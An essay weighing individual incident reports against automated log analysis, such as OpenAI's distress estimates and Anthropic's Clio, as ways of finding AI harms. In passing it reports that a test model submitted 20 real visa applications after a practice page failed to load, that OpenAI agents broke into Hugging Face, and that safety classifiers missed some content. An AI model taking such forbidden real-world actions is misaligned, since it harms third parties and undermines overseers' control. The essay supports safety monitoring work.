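# Individual incident reports for AI systems used billions of times

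## How incident reports are read, and how much AI is used

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of accidents, errors and near misses from the people who were there, so that others can avoid similar ones. Aviation has the best-known systems, and railways, hospitals and fire services have set up their own. Since about 2020, a few organisations have also collected reports of incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

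Unlike in these older fields, the company that runs a chatbot usually keeps a record of what the user typed and what the model produced, and software can search those records without waiting for a complaint. People disagree about what individuals' written accounts add when such searches are possible. The accounts may contain information that the records lack, or they may mainly help analysts find unusual cases worth a closer look.

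A *narrative report* is a person's free-text account of what happened in one event and, if the writer knows, why. A *voluntary reporting system* is a channel through which people can choose to send narrative reports. *Log analysis* is the automated examination of the records a provider keeps of AI interactions. Engineers often call these records telemetry. A *transcript* is the stored record of one conversation or of one automated agent's run through a task.

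Large-scale log analysis already exists, though much of it doesn't concern harm. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to sort messages by topic in a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. A program that labels messages in this way is called a *classifier*, and a provider can also build one to label a type of harm.

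*Triage* is quick sorting to decide which cases people examine closely. *Salience* is how readily the person affected notices a harm and connects it with the AI system. A pilot who drops below an assigned altitude may well hear about it from a controller within a minute, but a tenant who got slightly wrong advice about a lease from a chatbot may never find out. The *denominator* is the total number of interactions. Without it, a count of reports can't be turned into a rate. Five hundred complaints would be alarming from a thousand users but negligible from a billion.

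### One report's path through NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same spot and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel to warn TWA's.

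The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed to pay for such a channel and asked NASA to run it, because NASA neither investigates accidents nor punishes pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a set of slides with data to the end of 2023, describes the protection offered to pilots who report. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This applies only if the breach was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no FAA violation in the previous five years.

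One alert from 2023, for example, concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, near a radio beacon called Gipper. The pilots' and controllers' charts showed the loop running in different directions. A report of a problem like that goes through roughly the following stages.

A report reaches NASA by web form, by post, or through an airline that runs its own reporting programme and passes the reports on. Staff stamp it with the date and time. Within five working days, two analysts screen it, assign it a broad category and decide how much further work it deserves. This step is triage in the sense above. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one who recognises a hazard can issue an alert message that contains nothing to identify the reporter.

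Staff also look for other reports of the same event and combine them into a single record, for example when a pilot and a controller have both reported the same near miss.

ASRS keeps the broad category of every report, but only the reports that analysts select get detailed analysis. An analyst codes the narrative of each selected report by translating it into the standard terms of the ASRS taxonomy, so that later searches can find it. If part of the account is unclear, the analyst may phone the reporter and add the answers to the record.

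That call has to happen before NASA removes the reporter's identity. The identification strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and address and the time stamp. NASA sends the strip back to the reporter, who can later show it to the FAA as proof of filing, and deletes its own copy of those details. After a final check of the coding, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original. From then on, nobody can ask the reporter another question. NASA accepts this drawback because the promise of confidentiality is a large part of why people file reports.

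NASA can only send the alert to whoever has the authority to fix the problem, and the replies vary. In the Gipper case, the FAA confirmed the discrepancy and promised corrected charts by October 5, 2023. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that crews could mistake for part of an active taxi area. Charlotte's airport already knew of the problem and attributed it to a ramp controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions.

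The FAA tells users of the database that nobody investigates ASRS reports except through the alert programme, so the accuracy of most reports is unverified. It notes, for example, that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft fell in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's measurements. The recorder is evidently the better source for the size of a drop, but it would be of little help with a report that two charts disagree.

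### What the system handles and what it costs

ASRS at first received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 per working day. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing that justifies the programme's paperwork to the US government, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 for 2025. Of those, 240 would arrive on paper and 18,660 through the website. The other 107,100, about 85%, would come from airlines, which collect their employees' reports on their own forms and share selected data fields with NASA.

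Processing costs about $3 million a year, nearly all of it labour, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 reports. That average makes the method look less expensive than it is. NASA's sister system for railways also costs about $3 million, according to the same filing, but for an expected 4,000 reports, or $750 each. The most likely explanation is that most ASRS reports get a quick look and only a minority are fully processed, although a small programme also has fewer reports over which to spread its fixed costs. Reporters also contribute some 63,000 unpaid hours a year, assuming half an hour per report.

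By the end of 2023 ASRS had issued 7,436 alert messages from 2,068,784 reports, or one for every 278. NASA's breakdown of alerts by subject for 2014 to 2023 adds up to 1,556, against some 928,000 reports received in those years, or about one in 600. In February 2026 NASA counted 36 alerts and 8,846 reports, or about one in 246. A single month is weak evidence, but the variation suggests that the ratio depends on the mix of reports and the analysts' threshold for issuing an alert, as well as on how dangerous flying is.

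The other 277 reports are also useful. Some enter the database, which the public has searched more than 420,000 times since 2006, and some are used in the monthly newsletter or the research studies. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

ASRS reports cannot show how often incidents occur. In a caveat to the data, NASA gives the example of altitude deviations, cases where an aircraft strays from its assigned height. It receives several thousand reports of these a year, which may be more than half of all the deviations that occur or only a small fraction. Statisticians can easily look up the number of flights, but they don't know the reporting rate, the share of actual events that somebody reports, and they can't learn it by reading the reports more carefully.

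The same gap affects trends. AIN's *ACSF*, a trade-press article from 2025, describes a reporting programme for charter operators in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation that runs it suggested that the cause could be less winter weather and holiday traffic, safer flying, better training, or employees no longer taking part. No one could tell from the reports alone which explanation was right. ASRS reports fell by far more in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but better flying is an unlikely explanation because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft. The FAA therefore advises using ASRS to find hazards that deserve further analysis, not to measure distributions or trends in general.

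An AI provider, by contrast, can count its conversations exactly, so it has the denominator for an incident rate before it receives any reports.

### How much AI is used

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) has the newest figure for users, putting the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion on September 29. Message counts are scarcer and older. In mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 29,000 messages a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. By August the daily total had passed three billion, according to a company figure that CNBC reported and Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year* relays. No later daily count seems to be public.

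Three billion messages a day is almost certainly too low by now. That was a little over four messages a day for each weekly user, and at the same rate 1.2 billion weekly users would send about five billion. People may also be using the product more heavily. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened since October 2025 and found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

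Counts of chat messages also leave out use by other companies' software, which calls OpenAI's models through a programming interface. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI put that traffic at more than 15 billion tokens, or fragments of words, every minute. Often no person reads those exchanges as they happen, so no one can write a report about them. Both the chat and interface figures cover only OpenAI.

Still, three billion messages a day is the last published figure, and it is good enough for a rough comparison. Suppose that one message in a million led somebody to write a report. Nobody has measured the real share, and I chose one in a million because it is a round number. That would produce 3,000 reports a day, more than seven times the 408 that ASRS receives on a working day. People also use chatbots on weekends, so the yearly gap is larger, with about 1.1 million reports, or ten times what ASRS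 received in 2023. In a little over two years, the total would exceed all the reports that pilots and controllers have sent to NASA in half a century.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share, as the table shows.

| Messages that lead to a report | Reports per day | Multiple of the ASRS working-day intake | Yearly cost at $24 a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 300 | 0.7 | $2.6 million |
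| 1 in 1 million | 3,000 | 7.4 | $26 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 74 | $260 million |

Money is probably not the binding constraint in the first two rows, since a company with a billion users can afford $26 million. At the railway system's $750 a report, the middle row would cost over $800 million, which might be too much, but nobody would handle every report that way.

Finding people to read the reports looks harder. ASRS works because a retired captain can read three paragraphs about a landing approach and see what the writer left out. Its analysts have more than 600 years of combined experience, all in aviation. Reports about a general-purpose chatbot would concern medication, divorce, homework, tax and broken code, in dozens of languages, and no single profession would have the expertise to read them all that well. Software could do some of the first reading, and if it did this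 well, considerably fewer human readers would be needed.

### Public collections of AI incidents

AI has no incident reporting system as large as ASRS. The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, and the AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which opened in 2023. The AI Incident Database had recorded more than a thousand incidents by the end of 2025, while ASRS receives a thousand reports every three working days. The OECD's monitor lists thousands of incidents, largely because its software scans the world's press for possible cases.

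Both collections draw largely on news reports, which matters more than their size. A news story is rarely a narrative report in the sense above, because a journalist writes it, usually from second-hand information. A harm reaches the news only if somebody notices it and blames the AI system, and a newsroom finds it striking. Deaths, lawsuits and embarrassing mistakes by well-known companies easily meet these conditions, but bad advice that wastes an afternoon for each of a million people almost certainly doesn't, even if it does more damage in total. The collections are useful records of what has visibly gone wrong, but they provide very little evidence of how often things go wrong. They also contain too few first-hand accounts from users to be a good test of what such accounts could contribute.

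There are three views on what individual reports contribute. The first is that they still add distinct knowledge, because the people involved know things about causes and consequences that no transcript contains. The second is that automated log analysis makes them largely unnecessary, because it can cover every recorded interaction, provide the denominator for incident rates and find harms that no user noticed. The third is that reports are useful mainly for triage, because they point analysts to unusual cases, which the analysts then look up in the logs to learn what happened and how common it is.

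## The case for individual reports

The most experienced defenders of the view that reports add distinct knowledge are in aviation and medicine, and they readily admit that reports make poor statistics. In NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, from about 2002, the ASRS staff conceded that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, but valued the reports for finding and explaining hazards.

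*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases but not its habit of investigating reports. Managers asked staff to report everything, celebrated rising totals and charted them as if they measured safety. Of 1.7 million incidents reported to the National Health Service's national system, about a fifth were patient falls. Macrae would prefer hospitals to record common falls another way and keep the reporting system for serious, unusual or unexpected events. For AI, log analysis is an obvious candidate for recording common incidents.

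Macrae also sees a use for the biases that ruin the counts: "What makes for horrible statistics can make for wonderful learning". If safety staff publicise a hazard, more people notice and report it, which makes the trend line meaningless but gives analysts more examples to learn from.

This defence is narrow, because Macrae thinks that a report is at best a trigger for an investigation, and that the learning comes from the investigation. Others on the same side expect more from the reports themselves. One group had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care in England and Wales and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a letter replying to Macrae, the group agreed with him that simply collecting more reports is the wrong goal.

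### Harms that nobody has defined

A classifier looks for a behaviour that somebody has already described. A person writing a report can describe something that is on nobody's list.

*Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, reprints an ASRS report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up. A light confirms when the wheels are down, but the cockpit was busy and the pilot didn't notice that it was off. A horn should have given a second warning, but the pilot was wearing a new noise-cancelling headset. Three people tried the headsets on the ground and found that they masked the horn completely. A recorder could have shown that the horn sounded, but not whether the pilot heard it.

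The pilot suggested taking off one earpiece for landing. Another pilot told CHIRP, the British counterpart of ASRS, that flying with one ear uncovered was a significant risk, because crews misheard each other and had to ask for repeats. The first pilot had found a real hazard but perhaps not the right fix, which is a good reason to have analysts review reports before anyone adopts a remedy.

Another example is the painted cross that Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move after an ASRS alert. An airport representative replied to NASA that the area met the standards for markings, but accepted that crews might struggle to see the markings in bad weather. An inspector comparing the paint with the standard would have passed it, because the standard did not cover this hazard.

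Doctors make the same argument for the case report, a published account of one patient or a few. *The clinical case report*, a review of the method, says its major advantage is probably the ability to detect novelties. The medical community's first public concern that thalidomide caused birth defects came in a 1961 letter to the *Lancet*. Someone had to connect a newborn's malformed limbs with a pill the mother had taken months earlier. Individual reports also revealed the dangers in pregnancy of the acne drug isotretinoin and the transplant drug mycophenolate, according to *Safety surveillance for PrEP in pregnant and breastfeeding women*.

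Near misses are also hard to identify from a log, because whatever prevented the harm often happened outside the conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives a nurse ten times the correct dose and the nurse catches the mistake. The transcript would end with the wrong dose, just as it would if the patient had received the drug. Only the nurse could explain how the error was noticed, and that explanation may be the most useful part of a report, because it identifies a safeguard that works.

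Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss system for AI in 2023. Shrishak objected that existing incident collections rely on the media, which report harms after they have happened. The proposal would give developers, designers and deployers of AI systems incentives to share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive channel modelled on aviation's. These reporters would be closer to airline crews than to the general public, which affects how far the aviation precedent applies.

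The idea has since entered proposals for regulation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and piloting legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. One of its examples is the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legal thresholds can miss incidents, just as other definitions can. Californian officials said that this incident didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

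### Reasons and consequences

NASA's argument for ASRS is mostly about causes. NASA says an industry that wants to understand its people's mistakes should "simply ask the participants". Accident investigators often can't, because the crew may be dead and survivors have strong reasons not to admit a mistake. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* says investigators therefore have to reason backwards from incomplete facts to a plausible chain of causes, and are especially likely to go wrong about human error. But crews usually survive an incident and can explain it.

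In *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes once clipping the corner of restricted airspace in California and reporting it to ASRS. Another radio call had blocked the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and Accascina had understood the opposite of what the controller meant. Radar would show a plane where it shouldn't have been. A control tower recording might even contain the correct instruction, which would make the pilot look careless. Neither record would show what the pilot heard and reasonably took it to mean.

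Airlines are a useful comparison because they have something like logs. Analysts study flight data for warning signs such as approaches flown too fast or badly aligned with the runway, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). The industry still collects anonymous reports alongside that data, and regulators still protect them. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 FAA order that shields certain safety information that industry groups share, in order to encourage voluntary reporting. These practices count against the idea that good instruments automatically make people's accounts redundant, though they don't prove that the reports are worthwhile, since institutions keep many things out of habit.

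The argument about reasons is probably weaker for chatbots than for aircraft, because chatbot users often type out what they want and why, whereas a flight recorder contains hardly anything about the pilot's thinking. A transcript can show how a misunderstanding developed, but it is less likely to show what the user already believed, what a doctor had told them, or whether anybody else was relying on the answer.

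A stronger argument for individual reports is that they can record what happened after the conversation. Suppose someone asks whether an expense is tax-deductible, gets a confident yes, says thank you and leaves, then receives a penalty eight months later. Unless they come back to complain, the log will show only that they seemed satisfied with the answer.

Drug-safety reviewers depend on this sort of information. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to statistical work with drug reports, recommends reading the case narratives behind a new statistical finding to confirm it. Narratives have supplied the patient's medical history, the time course of the reaction and the tests doctors ran. Patients' own reports have described changes in their quality of life. However, Niederlohmann (2026), in *Documenting symptom and context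 changes in individual case safety reports*, suggests that reports may not clearly link changes in symptoms to the circumstances and the actions people took, though nobody has established how often this happens or how much it matters.

Public collections of AI incidents contain very few first-hand accounts from the people affected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three such collections. Every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform rather than directly from the child.

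Developers also have no logs of some AI use. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers who release a model for anyone to download can't easily observe what goes wrong with it. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the organisations that deploy the model.

### Acting on a single report

A regulator doesn't always need to know how common a harm is before acting on it. Drug safety has the most explicit rules for this. In that field, a *signal* is information suggesting a possible new harm that deserves investigation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells drug companies in *Guidance for Industry* that one well-documented report may be enough for a signal, particularly in two situations.

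In a positive rechallenge, a patient takes a drug and falls ill, recovers after stopping it, then takes it again and falls ill in the same way. This is in effect a small experiment, and it makes coincidence a much less likely explanation.

The other is an event that is extremely rare among people who don't take the drug. Suppose a liver disease strikes one person in a million each year, and 10,000 people take a new medicine for a year. If the medicine doesn't affect the risk, the expected number of cases among them is 0.01, so a single case is a hundred times what we'd expect. Under-reporting strengthens the suspicion, because any unreported cases would add to the excess. A regulator that watches thousands of drugs and diseases will still see coincidences like this, so one case justifies an investigation but not, by itself, a ban.

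For this calculation, the reviewer needs a rough idea of how common the disease is and how many people take the drug, but not the reporting rate, which is usually the hardest number to get.

After a signal, reviewers gather more data and judge whether the drug is the cause. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* lists the possible outcomes in the European Union, including a change to the product leaflet, urgent restrictions, a further study, and nothing beyond routine monitoring. How much evidence a decision-maker needs depends on the consequences of acting. Los Angeles airport could repaint a cross without knowing how many crews had misread it, but a regulator should know much more before taking a useful medicine away from patients.

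AI reports have a practical advantage over drug reports. An analyst can often do the rechallenge personally by entering the same prompt again, and no patient has to take a drug a second time. The result won't always be conclusive, because models can answer the same prompt differently and companies update them.

The rarity test carries over less well. Plenty of people made mistakes on their tax returns before chatbots existed, so one report of a bad return after a chat is weak evidence that the chatbot was at fault. The test works better for events that hardly ever happen without AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website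 and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and within days it put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Nobody seems to have needed to know what share of test runs ended this way. But the disclosure came from the company that ran the tests, so it is better evidence for acting on single events than for collecting reports from users.

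### The record of 462 withdrawn medicines

Drug safety is also the best-measured precedent. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that left the market because of suspected harm, found by searching regulators' records, World Health Organization lists, textbooks and medical databases. It grades the best evidence available before the year of each medicine's first withdrawal on a five-level scale. Case reports were the best evidence for 330 of the 462 medicines (71%), randomised trials for 27 and systematic reviews for six.

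That is an impressive share, but it has fallen. The table groups the medicines by the decade in which they were launched.

| Launched | Medicines later withdrawn | Case reports as best evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 68 | 58 | 85% |
| 1960s | 88 | 65 | 74% |
| 1970s | 77 | 54 | 70% |
| 1980s | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| 1990s | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| 2000–2008 | 26 | 9 | 35% |

These shares come from Onakpoya and colleagues' counts. Their printed percentages differ slightly for two decades, most noticeably the 1990s, where they have 64%. The last row covers only 26 medicines. The review found no withdrawals after 2013, so all 26 were withdrawn fairly soon after launch.

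The last row gives some reason to doubt the value of reports. Regulators relied on anecdotes when they had little else, and less so once better studies were available. AI providers already have detailed records, so their position may be more like that of a drug regulator in 2005 than in 1955.

The defenders reasonably answer that the review graded the best evidence behind a withdrawal, not the first clue. A doctor's letter may have prompted the trial that settled the matter, and the medicine would then count under trials. So neither the 35% nor the 71% is the share of harms that reports discovered. The 71% may also be a little too high, because the "case reports" level of evidence formally includes case-control studies, which compare patients with and without a disease.

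The review can't show how often case reports are right. It started from withdrawals, so it leaves out every report that didn't lead to one, and it didn't test whether each withdrawal was justified. Regulators often acted differently from one another, and 179 of the medicines were withdrawn in only one country. Withdrawals were also slow, with a median gap of six years between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal, or three years for medicines launched after 1960.

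Some evidence bears on whether routine records could have found the same harms. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for drug reactions in insurance claims and similar health data, probably medicine's nearest equivalent to log analysis. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cautions that good results on well-established reactions may not carry over to emerging ones, because people record and report the two differently. A similar doubt applies to any AI monitor that a company has tested only on failures it already knew about.

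### Where the case is weakest

Nobody verifies most ASRS reports. Macrae accepts that reports are unreliable and cites a saying in aviation safety that early reports are "often inaccurate and usually entirely wrong". On this view, a hospital that wants better information should improve its investigations and keep the form short. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI. Reporters would mark each item in a first report as known, estimated or unknown, and later reports would carry the same identification number so that analysts could correct the record as facts emerged.

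This is a good answer as long as somebody can investigate the reports. For a chatbot, finding out which reports are true usually requires the transcripts, so reports can hardly replace logs.

Self-selection is a harder problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes five filters between a harm and a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record on, and the database must then pick it up. If half the cases survived each filter, only about 3% would get through all five, and those that did would tend to be sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI.

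The defenders reply that discovery, unlike counting, needs only one report to get through. That's right for the headset and the horn. It doesn't help if practically no reports get through, as in the framework's example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. According to *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, even clinicians often don't report software problems that are ambiguous, recurrent or without immediate consequences, and may experience them only as frustration or extra work. More reporting channels wouldn't obviously fix this.

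The medical precedent also depends on who does the reporting. In Germany, for example, health professionals file most drug reports. They are trained to know what a disease normally looks like and which other causes to rule out, and they know which drug the patient took and at what dose. A person upset by a long conversation with a chatbot may have none of this knowledge, and may not be able to say which of several hundred messages caused the harm.

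Patients report drug reactions themselves, and *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that they seem to describe these reactions in more detail than professionals do, including more about the effect on daily life. But it also notes that the significance of patients' reports remains unsettled. This gives some support to the idea that untrained people can describe consequences well, and much less to the idea that they can identify causes.

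A more promising reply is that many AI users are experts in what they use it for. A pharmacist who checks a chatbot's dose, or a lawyer who looks up its citations, can recognise a failure about as well as a doctor can recognise an odd reaction. Shrishak's developers and deployers would have relevant training too, and *Opportunities for incident reporting* favours targeting particular disciplines over asking everyone for more. A system that relied on experts would lose some of the breadth that makes a billion users attractive as observers, and it would receive few reports of harms to people who use a chatbot alone at home.

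## The case for automated analysis of logs

Someone who uses a chatbot alone at home and is gradually losing touch with reality is unlikely to report it. They may not think anything is wrong, and often nobody else knows about the conversations. But the provider has the transcripts and can search them. People who want to rely mainly on log analysis find their best examples in cases like this, because the method doesn't depend on anyone noticing a harm.

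Software can also go through far more conversations than people will ever report. The provider knows how many it examined, so it can estimate *prevalence*, the share of all interactions or users affected by a harm. Once the software is running, it can also produce results within hours, whereas drug regulators often took years to act on reports.

### Counting a harm that someone has defined

Suppose a provider wants to know how often its chatbot tells people to stop taking prescribed medicine. Its staff first define what counts, including borderline cases such as "ask your doctor about stopping". Doctors then label a few thousand transcripts by hand. Engineers either train a classifier on those labels or give a language model the definition and ask it whether each transcript fits.

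They hold back some of the doctors' labels to test the classifier. The most important measures are *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases. If both are good enough, the provider runs the classifier on all its traffic or a random sample, and divides the number of cases by the number of transcripts.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most prominent figures of this kind, estimating the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress or dependence in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* compared these shares with the total of more than 800 million weekly users, which implies the numbers of people in the table.

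| What the conversations indicate | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap and can't be added up to get a total of three million people. In the suicide row, the message share is defined more loosely than the user share because it includes implicit signs.

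To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each type of conversation and asked outside mental health specialists to review the definitions. It then measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. It mentions a system that flags conversations but doesn't describe it, and it gives no sample size, margin of error or precision for the estimates. It calls them initial, says they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve, and warns that later measurements may not be comparable.

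Chance probably accounts for little of the uncertainty. In a random sample of a million users, 0.07% is 700 people, and chance would rarely change that number by more than about 50. Labelling errors could matter far more. If the system wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be mistakes.

The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of those users may already have been ill, and the chatbot may have helped some of them. But even if the figures are off by a factor of several, they establish that the problem involves a very large number of people, most of whom would probably never have appeared in an incident database.

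OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer shares. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, put weekly users at more than 900 million but didn't update the estimates. In October, the company released figures on teenagers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of them chat for more than three hours straight. That figure measures use, and a long conversation may be harmless. So the public can't tell whether the three shares have risen or fallen since 2025, although OpenAI presumably can.

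A provider can also use the same measurements to check whether a fix worked. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer responses that broke its guidelines in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and about 80% fewer in conversations showing emotional reliance. Counts of reports are a poor way to check a fix because they can fall without explanation, as charter operators' reports did.

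But OpenAI wrote the guidelines, built the measurement and announced the result. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on especially difficult conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. The two sets of figures use different baselines and conversations, so they don't contradict each other. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which limits how reliable a classifier trained on such labels can be.

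### Grouping conversations without a definition

Providers can't define every problem in advance, but they can use *clustering*, which groups similar transcripts or reports without defining the groups first. The best-documented system that does this for chatbots is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its model Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*.

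Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A language model reads each one and extracts attributes called facets, such as the user's request or the language of the conversation. The model writes the request as a short summary and is instructed to leave out private details. Ordinary code can extract simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

Another program converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For a large sample, the analyst may choose thousands of groups.

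A model then reads some of the summaries in each group, writes a title and description for the group, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. In one public dataset, a user asked why their crew in a Roblox game would want ranked matches against top crews. Clio placed this in a group about competitive gaming strategies, within a broader group about gaming and the sports business, which was itself under media and entertainment. An analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and then look at the narrower groups within them.

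Before anyone sees the results, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still includes private information. Anthropic turns off both safeguards for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts.

A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. The roughly $24 that ASRS spends on an average report would pay for Clio to analyze about 49,000 conversations. The analysis is much shallower than an experienced pilot's reading of a report, but the difference in price is large enough to favor the automated approach. Coverage is also incomplete, because Clio works on samples and the published research leaves out business customers.

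### How accurate Clio is

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories and had Claude generate narrower topics within each and write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped these without access to the categories, then assigned each group to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every language.

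Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about worrying subjects, such as drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Some of these categories overlapped, and the researchers also suspected that Claude's tendency to avoid writing about such subjects had made the test conversations worse.

People also checked the individual steps on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The main mistake was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

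These results are good evidence that the system can identify what a conversation is about, but weaker evidence that it can detect harm. Recognising that a conversation concerns tax is much easier than recognising that the tax advice was wrong, and the synthetic test covered only the first. Claude also wrote the test conversations, which may well be tidier than real ones.

### What Clio found in existing safety systems

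Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by the classifiers Anthropic already used to detect breaches of its rules. They had a model score, from 1 to 5, how concerning each conversation in a random sample was. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers concentrated on groups where the measures differed.

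Some of the disagreements were false alarms. The classifiers had often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details and the rules prohibit tracking people. They had also flagged questions about computer security and discussions of how much damage a Dungeons & Dragons character can do with a sword.

Other disagreements suggested that the classifiers had missed material they should have flagged. They often overlooked sexually explicit text when the user had asked for it to be translated. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

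None of these is an exact error rate, because the comparison treats the model's score as the truth. When the researchers checked that score against people's ratings of 200 conversations, the rank correlation was 0.84, which is high but leaves room for error. Still, a developer can act on knowing that a classifier misses translations, and a user who got the translation they wanted had little reason to report it.

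Clio also detected misuse that no individual could have reported, which is probably the best single example in favour of log analysis. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the work, describes a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines. Each conversation was within the rules when read alone, and the abuse became apparent only when Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts and staff investigated them.

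### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The system clusters answers to open questions and counts answers to multiple-choice ones, so it now does both exploratory grouping and classification.

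The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. If that is right, there are many opportunities for serious mistakes that go unnoticed, though the finding doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

The guidance for these researchers is much more cautious than the 2024 accuracy figures might suggest. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) notes that those figures came from questions about topics. They don't apply to groups based on the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because nobody validated such groups in the original study.

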